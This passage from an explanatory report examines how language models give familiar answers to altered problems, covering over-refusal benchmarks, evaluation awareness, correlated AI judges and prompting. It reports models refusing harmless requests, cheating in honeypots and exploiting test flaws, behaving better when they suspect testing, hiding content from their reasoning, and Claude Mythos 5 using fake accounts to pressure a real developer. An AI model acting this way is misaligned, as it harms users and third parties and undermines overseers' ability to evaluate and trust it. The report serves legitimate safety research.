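Answer thrashing is close to a pure case of monitoring without control, because the model has found the answer it takes to be right but this doesn't determine what it writes. GLM-5.1 showed a milder version of this problem when it went ahead with most of the tasks it had recognised as impossible. In the Karpathy example, by contrast, Claude acted on its internal signal, but the signal was misleading.

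Answer thrashing may also be a recall error, depending on where the unwanted answer comes from. If training had rewarded that answer, for example because of a mistake in an answer key, the model would be repeating a learned answer that contradicts its own working. Telling the model to think longer would then do little good, because its working has already led to the other answer.

Anthropic also examined emotion-related features during these episodes, and Papirus reports that features for panic and frustration were active. These features don't prove that the model feels anything, but they could be a useful sign of conflict. Written working that contains both answers can also reveal the conflict, since even a simple program could detect that they disagree. A user who sees only the final answer gets no such warning, and in an ordinary recall error there may be no second answer.

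## Moral dilemmas, harmless requests and safety tests that resemble known ones

Companies also train models to behave well, and a model can learn good behaviour the way it learns the answer to a riddle. It may defend a patient's interests or refuse a dangerous request because the wording resembles examples from its training. That response is right in familiar cases, so to tell whether the model is reasoning, researchers need similar-looking cases in which it is wrong, as they do with riddles.

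### Dilemmas with the conflict removed

The philosopher Philippa Foot introduced the trolley problem in 1967. In the best-known version, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a bystander can pull a lever to send it down another track, where it will kill one. Some people would pull the lever because fewer people would die. Others object to causing a death deliberately.

cpldcpu (2024), in *Misguided Attention*, a public collection of altered puzzles, sends the trolley towards "five dead people" and puts one living person on the other track. Pulling the lever now kills someone and saves nobody, so both sides of the usual debate should leave it alone. The shortcut answer is to pull it. According to a note beside the prompt, only GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo solved the problem. The note gives no success rates, and it dates from November 2024 at the latest.

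Even a right answer to this problem is weak evidence of reasoning, because the original trolley problem has two familiar answers. A model may leave the lever alone because it has learned the argument against deliberate killing, without taking into account that the five people are dead. A paired version, with five living people on the main track and one dead person on the other, would expose this.

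cpldcpu observed that models got steadily better at the collection as a whole, especially with the arrival of o1. Newer models may have learned the public prompts, though.

Some altered dilemmas can't show whether a model is recalling an answer. In Opper's *AI Roundtable Poll*, the five people had tied themselves to the track on purpose, while the one on the other track had tripped and fallen there. Gemini 3.1 Pro voted to do nothing and pointed out that the classic problem assumes equally innocent victims. Grok 4.20 voted to pull the lever, which matches the stock answer, but its explanation also mentioned how the six people came to be there and gave more weight to the number of lives. Reasonable people could disagree about this case, so neither vote is a recall error. The version in which the five people are already dead is a better test because there is nothing to weigh against the sixth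 person's life.

A more realistic example is a standard dilemma in medical ethics, in which parents refuse on religious grounds to let doctors give their child a life-saving blood transfusion. The usual advice is to override the refusal. In *Pitfalls of large language models in medical ethics reasoning*, Soffer, Sorin and colleagues (2025) changed the case so that the parents had already agreed to the transfusion. According to Mount Sinai's announcement, many models still recommended overriding the parents.

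The advice would sound conscientious to anyone who hadn't read the case, because a child's life matters more than the parents' objection. The principle is right, but the model applies it to the facts of a different case. A hospital that followed the advice might seek a court order against parents who had already consented.

Soffer and colleagues ran each of their questions ten times on seven models, according to an extract from the paper in Mind Matters (2025). They concluded that models "revert to responses rooted in familiar associations". Repeating the questions makes it less likely that the errors were flukes, but it doesn't establish their cause. For example, a model might have treated the parents' consent as a mistake in the written case. In the paper's abstract, the researchers propose only that patterns in the training data "may contribute" to the errors. The models they tested include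 o1 but none from 2026.

### Refusing harmless requests

A programmer who asks how to kill a Python process wants to stop a program. Some early chatbots refused to help, apparently because the word "kill" often appears in requests that a model should refuse.

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) tests whether models refuse harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones. It contains 250 such prompts and 200 contrasting prompts that are harmful. Meta's Llama 2, with its original instructions, refused more than a third of the harmless prompts outright. The paper attributes such refusals to models relying too heavily on particular words.

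The model that pulls the lever in the altered trolley problem recommends harm because the wording suggests a situation in which many people would accept it, while the model that won't discuss Python withholds harmless help because the wording suggests a dangerous request. Both responses follow the wording and would stay the same if the facts that justify them disappeared. A company that made its model refuse more often would reduce the first kind of error but increase the second.

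Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2025) found such a trade-off in *OR-Bench*, a much larger collection of harmless prompts that look harmful. Across 32 models, those that refused more harmful requests generally refused more harmless ones too. A model that could tell the two apart by their purpose could refuse the harmful requests and still answer the harmless ones. Most of the 32 models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results are a poor guide to how often models refuse in late 2026.

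Not every refusal of a harmless request is a recall error, because the model can't see who is asking. Suppose that a share *p* of the people who send a certain request mean harm. Let *H* be the cost of helping one of them and *B* the cost of turning away a person who doesn't. Refusing is the better policy when

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *B*, or equivalently *p* > *B*/(*B* + *H*)

If helping a dangerous person is 99 times as bad as disappointing a harmless one, the model should refuse whenever more than 1 per cent of senders mean harm. It will then turn away up to 99 harmless people for each dangerous one, even if it reasons correctly every time. This argument could justify refusing some ambiguous questions about poisons, but not refusing the programmer, since practically nobody who asks about a Python process plans to hurt anyone.

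### When a model recognises the test

Before a company releases a model, its staff and outside evaluators test whether the model lies, cheats or exceeds its instructions when it gets the chance. These tests have recognisable features, such as an invented company or a password left in plain view. A model that has learned to behave well in such situations may pass without being equally reliable in others.

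Recent models often consider whether they are being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a report by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, one of Anthropic's strongest models, considered in 96 per cent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Such evaluations test whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its thoughts, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the same research.

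A model that considers whether it is being tested may not be sure that it is, and even a model that is sure may behave as usual. The 96 per cent figure also needs to be compared with ordinary use. If Mythos 5.2 suspects a test as often in real work, the suspicion is a habit and doesn't help it tell tests from real use. If it rarely suspects one there, its behaviour in tests could differ systematically from its behaviour with users.

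A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Let *a* be the share of cases in which a model suspects a test, *m*₁ its rate of misbehaviour when it does, and *m*₂ its rate when it doesn't. Its overall rate is

*a* × *m*₁ + (1 − *a*) × *m*₂

Suppose a model misbehaves 1 per cent of the time when it suspects a test and 10 per cent of the time when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 96 per cent of test cases, evaluators will measure a rate of 0.96 × 1 + 0.04 × 10 ≈ 1.4 per cent. If it suspects a test in only 10 per cent of its real work, the true rate there is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.1 per cent, more than six times as high. If suspicion makes no difference to its behaviour, the two rates are equal and the test is accurate however often the model suspects it.

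Nobody has published *m*₁ and *m*₂ for Mythos 5.2, but Anthropic measured something related, as cheema (2026) explains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed transcripts from an automated audit, and a judge scored each from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a real choice.

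| Model | Audit transcripts in which awareness of a test shaped a choice |
| --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |

These scores don't measure whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much, and cheema criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of either. A model that merely chose to mention its suspicion could count the same as one that abandoned a plan to cheat. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as one limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

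Evaluators can't tell whether a model noticed a test just by searching its written reasoning for mentions of one. 凤凰网 reports that GPT-6 Astra can solve, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For earlier models, the limit was problems that would take the student about 6 minutes. A model that can do this much without writing it down may well be able to notice a test without writing that down. When AISI told models to leave specified content out of their reasoning, recent models did this better than earlier ones, though they struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical paper behind AISI's findings, that some of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening faster than they expected.

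### Recognition without recall, and recall without recognition

Recognising a test and recalling a good response can each happen without the other. A model may decline to use a stolen password because similar scenes in its training ended in refusal, without suspecting a test. Another may realise the scene is artificial and still work out that using the password would be wrong. A third may behave well only because it believes someone is watching.

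More realistic test settings would help when a model behaves well because it thinks it is being watched, but not when it recalls a response, since a realistic setting can still contain a familiar temptation. To detect recall, evaluators need a temptation unlike those in training, or a familiar one with a changed fact that makes the usual good response wrong, as in the transfusion case.

Evaluators can isolate the effect of recognition by keeping the task the same and changing only the information the model gets about whether it is being tested. peralice (2026) did roughly this in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, using Claude Fable 5.2, the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 but with stronger safeguards. The task was a *honeypot*, a test that deliberately offers an easy way to cheat. In some runs, peralice added an opening line saying that the environment was part of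 a benchmark of agent behaviour.

| Model | Cheated without the line | Cheated with the line |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The line removed about four-fifths of the newer model's cheating and hardly affected the older one's. Both conditions offered the same opportunity to cheat, so a learned habit of behaving well whenever that opportunity appears can't explain the drop. But the model could reasonably take the line as guidance about the task, since it shows that somebody cares how the model behaves. The model may also have learned to associate the phrase with good conduct, in which case recognizing it would trigger a recalled response. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the figures come from a single honeypot.

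Across a larger set of honeypots, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10 per cent of runs, and in most of the honeypots it hardly ever cheated. Claude Opus 5.5, the next most honest model, cheated in about 30 per cent of runs. peralice then tried a programming task that had exploitable flaws but was not designed as a honeypot. Fable 5.2 exploited the flaws by moving work outside the part of the program that the test measured and by tuning its solution to the test's own examples. One task can't establish a general pattern, but this is what one would expect from a model that has learned to resist recognisable traps without becoming equally honest in ordinary work.

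### Mistaking real people for part of a test

A model that expects tests can also mistake a real situation for one. During an AISI security evaluation in July 2026, an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve harmful code.

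Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated people who were part of the evaluation. In the original incident, it had made the same mistake about real people. This closely resembles a recall error. The situation looked like a familiar exercise in which attacks hurt nobody, but the usual behaviour was wrong because the people were real.

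But a mistaken belief may not have caused the attacks. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it would say, if asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. It may have used the supposed simulation to justify attacks it would have made anyway, much as other models invented facts to defend a familiar answer to a puzzle. Or it may have known that the people were real but failed to connect this with its actions until asked, as Sonnet 4.5 often did with the car wash. One explanation is much more worrying than the other, and we can't tell from the model's stated reasons which is correct.

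Järviniemi and colleagues found similar behaviour in other companies' models. They recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model wrote that it was in a simulation. This is sensible, because a model that attacks whenever it believes the targets are simulated would also attack real people if it mistook them for simulated ones.

Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this is because of improved training or awareness of being tested. Either would produce good behaviour in the test, so repeating the test can't show which explanation is right.

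### Teaching reasons as well as rules

If models learn good behaviour as a set of responses to familiar situations, one remedy is to teach them why each response is right. A model that understands why doctors override parents who refuse treatment for their child should see that the reason no longer applies when the parents agree.

OpenAI adopted this aim in its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, which it revised in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argues that models must understand human intentions and values to use good judgement where their instructions don't cover the situation. The document now rests on five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage that warns against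 literal instruction-following, which fails in cases that nobody fully anticipated, and against a model privately deciding what a person "really" wants. Giving a model more freedom to interpret requests helps with the first problem, but it also gives the model more freedom to replace an unusual request with the usual one.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude generally favours good values and judgement over strict rules, and explains its reasons to the model. It gives the example of a rule that Claude should always recommend professional help when a conversation turns to emotional topics. Such a rule ties the response to the topic, as does a refusal triggered by the word "kill". The constitution warns that if Claude learned to follow the rule even when it didn't help the person, Claude might come to see itself as caring more about protecting itself than about the person.

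The Model Spec also tells the model to treat the side effects of its actions as real, even if the task looks like a simulation, unless explicitly instructed otherwise. The constitution, as quoted by cheema, asks Claude to behave consistently "whether or not you think you're being tested or observed". A model that followed this advice would not need to work out whether a developer was real before deciding to leave him alone.

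A document can't ensure that a model follows it. Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) reports that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. The company is exploring new training methods to teach the values, but the results are still to come, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

A model can also memorise reasons. In the transfusion case, the models had a good reason for their advice but didn't check whether it applied. Mowshowitz makes a related criticism of the new Spec, that in many of its added examples several considerations all support the same answer. A model could get those right just by giving the familiar response. Examples in which the familiar response conflicts with the principle, such as the case of the parents who have agreed, would be better for both teaching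 and testing models.

Some evidence suggests that teaching models to reason about principles helps in unfamiliar situations. In deliberative alignment, a model learns the text of its safety rules and practises reasoning about them before it answers. Guan, Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the method in *Deliberative Alignment* (2024) and reported that it made models both more resistant to misuse and less likely to refuse harmless requests. If the models had only become more cautious, they would have refused more harmless requests as well as more harmful ones.

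Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) applied the method to covert behaviour, such as secretly breaking rules or hiding information, in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. Across 26 evaluations that differed from the training material, OpenAI's o3 acted covertly in 13 per cent of cases before the training and 0.4 per cent after it. Memorised answers can't easily explain such a large improvement on unfamiliar tasks.

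But the models often wrote that they were probably being tested. Covert behaviour became rarer when the researchers raised this awareness and more common when they lowered it. Schoen and colleagues therefore couldn't rule out that part of the improvement came from the models getting better at recognising tests.

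## When AI judges and human reviewers miss the same error

Developers can't read everything their models produce, so they use other models to check it. These AI judges grade test answers, select training data, supply reward scores for training and monitor for misconduct in use. Some of the studies described earlier also used them; Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, marked the riddles. A judge may miss another model's recall error, because a judge that learned from much the same text tends to favour the same familiar answer.

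### How much agreement is worth

If three checkers each miss 10 per cent of errors and their misses are independent, all three will miss one error in 1,000 (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If they always miss the same errors, all three will miss one in ten, and the second and third checkers will catch no additional errors.

A user who sees that three checkers approved an answer can't tell whether the checkers miss errors independently or all miss the same ones. Suppose that one answer in ten is wrong, and that each checker accepts every right answer and one in ten of the wrong ones. If the checkers miss errors independently, about one in 9,000 of the answers that all three approve is wrong. If they all miss the same errors, one in 91 is wrong, the same as with a single checker.

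Real checkers fall somewhere in between. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for two of them. If the checkers accept shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of false claims, and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, the share that both accept is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

When one checker accepts 10 per cent of false claims and another accepts 5 per cent, the share that both accept is 0.5 per cent if their errors are independent, and 5 per cent if the first checker also makes every error the second makes. The share is 2.9 per cent if their errors have a correlation of 0.36, which Gorbett and colleagues measured within model families by one method. At that correlation, a developer who reviews only the claims on which the checkers disagree would find 43 per cent of the second checker's errors, compared with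 90 per cent if the errors were independent.

Correlations between pairs of checkers can understate the risk that everyone in a larger group misses the same error. Suppose that 5 per cent of errors look right to every checker, and that each checker independently misses about 5 per cent of the rest, so each misses about 10 per cent overall. Three checkers together would still miss about 5 per cent of all errors, and a hundred checkers would miss about the same share.

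Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, all failed the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems. That is 5.2 per cent, while the correlations between pairs of models predicted about 2.3 per cent. A program marked the answers against a key, so a mistake in the key would also make every model appear to fail, and a few such mistakes would matter with only 17 problems.

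### How often models share a wrong answer

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Among 71 models on 14,042 questions, the average was 60 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for random choice among the three wrong options. Among 349 models on another set of 12,032 questions, most with nine wrong options, the average was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent for random choice. Models from the same company chose the same wrong option more often. More accurate models also did so, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

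Random choice is a low baseline, though. Examiners write wrong options to be tempting, so two solvers who had never read the same text might still choose the same one. Also, if the answer key is wrong, two accurate models will agree and both be marked wrong.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found that 15 models misjudged the same estimation problems in the same direction, and it lists similar explanations. Errors in the answer key were not the main cause there, but the study doesn't separate the effect of similar training text from the effect of the problems themselves. The problem of the two colliding balls is clearer evidence of a shared habit, because the researchers knew which wrong answer the familiar method would produce, and seven of nine configurations gave it.

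Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers as the key for marking another's. These judges overrated models less accurate than themselves because they marked shared errors as correct. They underrated more accurate models because they marked correct answers wrong whenever their own answers were wrong.

An actual judge reads an answer and decides whether it is right, which might work better than comparing it with the judge's own. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine models judge the written answers of 39 others without a key. They measured how alike two models are by

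(observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Two models that are each right 90 per cent of the time would agree on about 81 per cent of questions by chance. If they actually agree on 90 per cent, their similarity is (0.90 − 0.81) ÷ (1 − 0.81) = 0.47. The full measure also uses the probabilities the models give to each option.

All nine judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers adjusted for the models' accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted 71 per cent of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, and 67 per cent of those from Llama-3.1-70B. But on multiple-choice versions of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41 per cent and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51 per cent.

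Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that the more capable ones made more similar mistakes. They acknowledge that these are correlations. To show that similarity causes the favouritism, someone would have to make a model less similar to its judge without making it worse.

### Panels of judges in 2026

Developers often combine judges from several companies, hoping their errors will differ. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine judges from seven model families on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The judges decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The answer chosen by most of 100 people counted as correct.

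The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent votes that would carry as much information:

9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

Adding judges cannot raise the panel's effective number of independent judges above 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.6, unless the new judges are less correlated with the rest. The panel's majority was right 72.0 per cent of the time, and its best member was right 71.8 per cent of the time. When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time, compared with an expected 99.99 per cent for nine independent judges.

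The same calculation gave between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes for human annotators on three sets of questions. That comparison favours the annotators, because their majority defined the right answer. Some of the AI judges' shared "errors" may be reasonable readings that most annotators didn't choose.

A majority can also outvote a member that is right. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, while the best single model scored 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions. Models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time.

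Judges seem especially likely to share an error when one of them makes it confidently. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 84 confident errors by one specialised judge. Three language models repeated them in 218 of 252 verdicts, when about 121 repeats were expected. The paper suggests that the written criteria may have pointed clearly to one answer while the human label gave another, in which case the label could be wrong.

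Choosing judges from different model families gives limited protection against shared errors. In tests of 15 open models by Gorbett and colleagues, it lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26 by one method, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. By a second method, that share rose from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, had more success by choosing models whose replies to unrelated prompts had different structures. Their five-model panels gave about a tenth fewer wrong majority answers than equally capable panels.

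### When the judge already has the right answer

A judge that is given the correct answer should catch the error, since it only has to compare two answers. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replacing the supplied answer with a false one and telling 13 judges to mark replies against it. A judge that followed the instruction would accept a reply that matched the false answer and reject one that gave the true answer. The table shows how often four of the judges marked correctly on science questions when the replacement was a random answer of the same type.

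| Judge | Original answer supplied | False answer supplied |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| Qwen-3-30B, thinking | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |

Guessing would give 50 per cent accuracy. In a separate test, the drop in accuracy almost disappeared when the supplied answer matched the judge's own. The judges could therefore follow the instruction, and they failed because it conflicted with what they had learned. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step increased its drop in accuracy on these science questions, but reduced it when the false answer was more plausible.

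Real answer keys contain mistakes, so a judge that rejects a false key could be useful. But when a problem has been changed, the right answer looks false. A judge like GPT-4o might mark "father" wrong in the altered surgeon riddle even if "father" is the answer in the key. This weakness seems much smaller in newer judges, since GPT-5 lost no more than 2.8 points on any of the four question sets.

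The instructions can also cause a judge to grade the changed version of a problem as if it were the familiar one. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade 480 replies to their paired everyday choices, for which a program had already recorded the right verdict. When the judge saw only the question, the right answer and the reply, it agreed with the program every time. They then gave it the same notes for both versions of a pair, which described the requirement, such as needing a vehicle at a drive-through, and named the shortcut answer.

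The judge was still right about all 360 replies to versions where the requirement applied, but it marked 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong where the requirement didn't apply. Li and colleagues conclude that a judge told about a requirement enforces it even where it doesn't apply.

Their figures suggest a further cause, because the judge also rejected all 24 wrong answers to the versions without the requirement. A judge that only enforced the requirement would have accepted them. The judge may have rejected the shortcut answer because the notes named it for the first version, even though it is the right answer for the second. Either way, a researcher who relied on this judge would have concluded that the models almost never adapt when a requirement disappears.

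Models are still useful for catching many errors. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had three models check their own solutions to hard mathematics problems step by step, and compared their verdicts with those of human annotators. Each model usually judged a larger share of steps accurately than it had solved correctly. A checker that approved every step would score the same on both measures, so a model with a higher checking score must have rejected more bad steps than good ones.

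### What readers can tell from an answer

A person who reviews a model's answer usually sees only the text. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how much readers can learn from it. Each of 301 participants in the United States read 40 questions with a model's answer and estimated the probability that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 had answered multiple-choice questions from many subjects, and a small version of GPT-4o had answered trivia questions.

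The researchers compared these estimates with the probabilities that the models had assigned to their own answers. The participants never saw those probabilities. The main measure was how often a right answer was rated more likely to be correct than a wrong one, which would happen half the time by guessing. This happened 75 to 78 per cent of the time with the models' probabilities and 59 to 60 per cent with the estimates of people who read the ordinary explanations. The models therefore had information about their own reliability that their explanations didn't convey. According to *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), published results for models' own confidence on factual questions still mostly fall between 70 and 85 per cent.

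In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations and how sure they sounded. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their success rate was 54 per cent with long explanations and 57 per cent with a bare statement such as "I am not sure that the answer is B".

Readers also overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions. The study may exaggerate this, because the researchers chose many questions on which the models were unsure, and the models got only about half of the multiple-choice questions right. Someone used to a more reliable chatbot would guess too high. Most participants also knew little about the subjects. When they rejected the model's choice, they were right 33 per cent of the time, while the model was right on 39 per cent of the same questions, so they would have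 done better to trust it.

The gap narrowed when the researchers selected explanations whose wording matched the model's own confidence. That would help a reader with low-confidence answers, but not with a recall error made with high confidence.

### Why routine answers get the least checking

Reviewers have limited time, so they sensibly start with answers that look doubtful. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers and 50 are wrong. In 30 of these, the model wavers or the AI judges disagree. The other 20 are recall errors that the model states confidently and every judge accepts. A reviewer who checks the 100 most doubtful answers finds the 30 errors, almost one for every three checks. The remaining 900 answers contain the 20 recall errors, or one for every 45 answers.

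On these numbers, starting with the doubtful answers is the best use of the reviewer's time, but it leaves all 20 recall errors uncorrected. The reviewer may also conclude that the remaining answers are sound. A random sample of 90 of those answers would contain two errors on average, enough to suggest a problem if the reviewer recognises them.

A human reviewer may miss a model's error on a familiar-looking problem, because a problem the model treats as routine often looks routine to a person too. In the economics study, the misleading passage reduced the models' accuracy most on the problems they had rated easiest. A team that sent an expert only the problems the models had rated hard would have missed many of these errors.

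Checking for contradictions won't reliably find recall errors either. Gorbett and colleagues paired each false claim with its opposite, so accepting both revealed a mistake without an answer key. But a model that accepts "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and rejects "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" is consistent, even though both answers are wrong. Similarly, a model that gives the surgeon riddle's familiar answer will probably accept that the surgeon is the boy's mother and deny that the surgeon is his father.

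### Checks that don't depend on familiar text

Calculators, program tests and proof checkers don't learn from text, so they have no tendency towards a familiar answer. Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, describes an AI judge that praised a fault in a program because it shared the misconception behind it. Separate tests exposed the fault by running the code. The proof checker Lean gives the same kind of protection on a far larger scale, so people can accept Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis without trusting the judgement of Claude or another model.

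Such a check is reliable only if it is applied to the right problem. In the atmospheric science traps, the computer ran the programs correctly, but the programs used a formula that didn't fit the problem. Tests have the same limitation if the model that wrote the code also wrote the tests, because both may contain the same mistake. Lean confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but someone still has to confirm that the statement expresses the intended problem. If a model translated the puzzle with 15 purple chameleons into the famous version with 13, Lean would accept a valid proof about the wrong puzzle. This risk is small for the Riemann hypothesis, because mathematicians know its statement well and can check the formal version without reading the whole proof.

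For factual claims, the nearest equivalent is a source document. *JuryProbe* (2026) proposes identifying when judges' agreement is unreliable and checking those claims against sources. But if another model does the checking, it may rely on its own memory instead of the source, as GPT-4o did with the supplied answers. A person or a simple text search could at least confirm that the quoted passage exists.

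For many practical questions, no program can check the answer when someone needs it. People have to act on a forecast before they know whether it is right. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77 on 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. A doctor can re-examine the patient or order a test, but no program can determine whether parents' consent should change the advice about a transfusion.

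Much alignment work also depends on judgements of this kind, such as whether a reply was honest or whether a model sincerely believed its targets were simulated. Researchers can still measure how often their AI judges make the same mistakes by testing them on cases people have already settled, including altered versions of familiar ones.

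## What reduces the error, and by how much

Judges and reviewers look for recall errors after a model has made them, while longer thinking, better prompts and further training aim to prevent them. Each of these preventive methods has worked in some cases, but the gains are often smaller than they first appear because the methods can also move a model away from the familiar answer when it is right.

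### Longer thinking

Thinking mode gives a model more chances to use the fact that rules out the familiar method, but its measured effect ranges from clearly better performance to much worse performance.

| Problems | Comparison | Effect of thinking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Atmospheric traps (Ran and colleagues) | Four models, thinking off and on | Failures fell by 4, 15, 10 and 7 points |
| Easy variants of ten famous puzzles (Jang and colleagues) | Four models, thinking off and on | Right answers fell by 21, 0, 31 and 27 points |
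| Variants of 25 classic puzzles (Mukhopadhyay and colleagues) | Different models from three companies | Thinking models scored 30, 10 and 8 points higher |
| Economics with a misleading passage (Akimitsu) | Different models | The passage cost thinking models 2.5 points less, possibly by chance |

The atmospheric trap tests and Jang's puzzle tests both compared each model with thinking on and off, but the effects were in opposite directions. The age of the models may explain part of this difference, since Jang and colleagues ran their tests in May 2025.

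The problems also differ in difficulty. An atmospheric trap is about as hard as the original problem, and working through it may bring the altered condition into the calculation. The puzzle variants are trivial. If the rabbits are infertile, there is nothing to calculate, and the models gave the solution to the original puzzle instead. If this explains the difference, thinking helps when a model has to work out the deciding fact or its consequences, as in the car wash question, and can hurt when the fact is plainly stated but looks too simple to be meant. Testing the same current models on both kinds of problem would show whether this is right.

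Ran and colleagues found that thinking lowered the failure rate but did not reliably lead models to check whether the usual approach applied. Across their whole benchmark, thinking improved accuracy less for stronger models but still required substantial extra computation.

Accuracy can also fall as models think for longer. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) built tasks to find out when this happens, because standard arithmetic tests don't reveal it. Accuracy declined little with longer thinking on the 2023 contest tasks, where larger models had done worse, so longer thinking and larger model size seem to cause different failures.

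The number of steps in a solution is a poor guide to whether its answer is right. In the study by Mukhopadhyay and colleagues, Alibaba's Qwen averaged 51 steps in its wrong answers to puzzle variants and once wrote 179, while Llama averaged 5. But Qwen was the most accurate of the five open models they compared.

In the economics study, Akimitsu scored how consistent each model's final answer was over five attempts, with 1 for an answer that never changed. The misleading passage lowered this score by 0.015 in models that think by default and raised it by about 0.017 in models with no thinking mode. Akimitsu concludes that a model without thinking repeats one wrong answer, while a thinking model's answer changes between attempts. The difference is statistically clear but tiny, since average scores stayed near 0.87. Repeating a question is therefore only slightly more likely to expose an error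 in a thinking model than in one without thinking.

### Prompts

One prompt eliminated the error on the car wash question, at least when used on its own. Jo used STAR, a job interview framework, to have the model set out the situation, task, action and result in that order. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered correctly in 0 of 20 attempts without these steps and 17 of 20 with them. Adding details about the user and her car raised the figure to 19, and also adding a note that the car was dirty after a road trip raised it to 20.

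Jo credits the "task" step. In all 17 right answers the model had described a task about the car, such as getting it to the car wash, and in the three wrong ones it had described a task about the person. The steps make the model write down the purpose of the trip before it recommends anything, without adding any facts, and the recommendation then has to follow from that text.

In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, Jo gave the same steps to Claude Sonnet 4.6. With the steps alone, the model answered correctly in all 100 attempts. Jo then placed the steps inside the prompt for InterviewMate, an interview-coaching product, which is more than 60 lines long. The model answered correctly in 0 of 20 attempts with one user profile and 6 of 20 with another.

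The longer prompt also told the model to "lead with specifics". Jo argues that this made it state a conclusion before working through the steps. In a separate manual test, one reply opened with "Short answer: Walk", but the steps then led it to point out that the user had to drive the car there, and it ended by recommending driving.

This explanation is plausible, but the two prompts differ in many ways, and Jo didn't try removing that one instruction. All the trials ran with thinking mode off. A model that thinks before it replies might work through the steps first, whatever order the prompt sets for the reply. Jo also never gave Sonnet 4.6 the question without the steps, so some of its perfect score may be due to the newer model.

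Jo also asked only the ordinary question, so the steps may just have made the model recommend driving every time.

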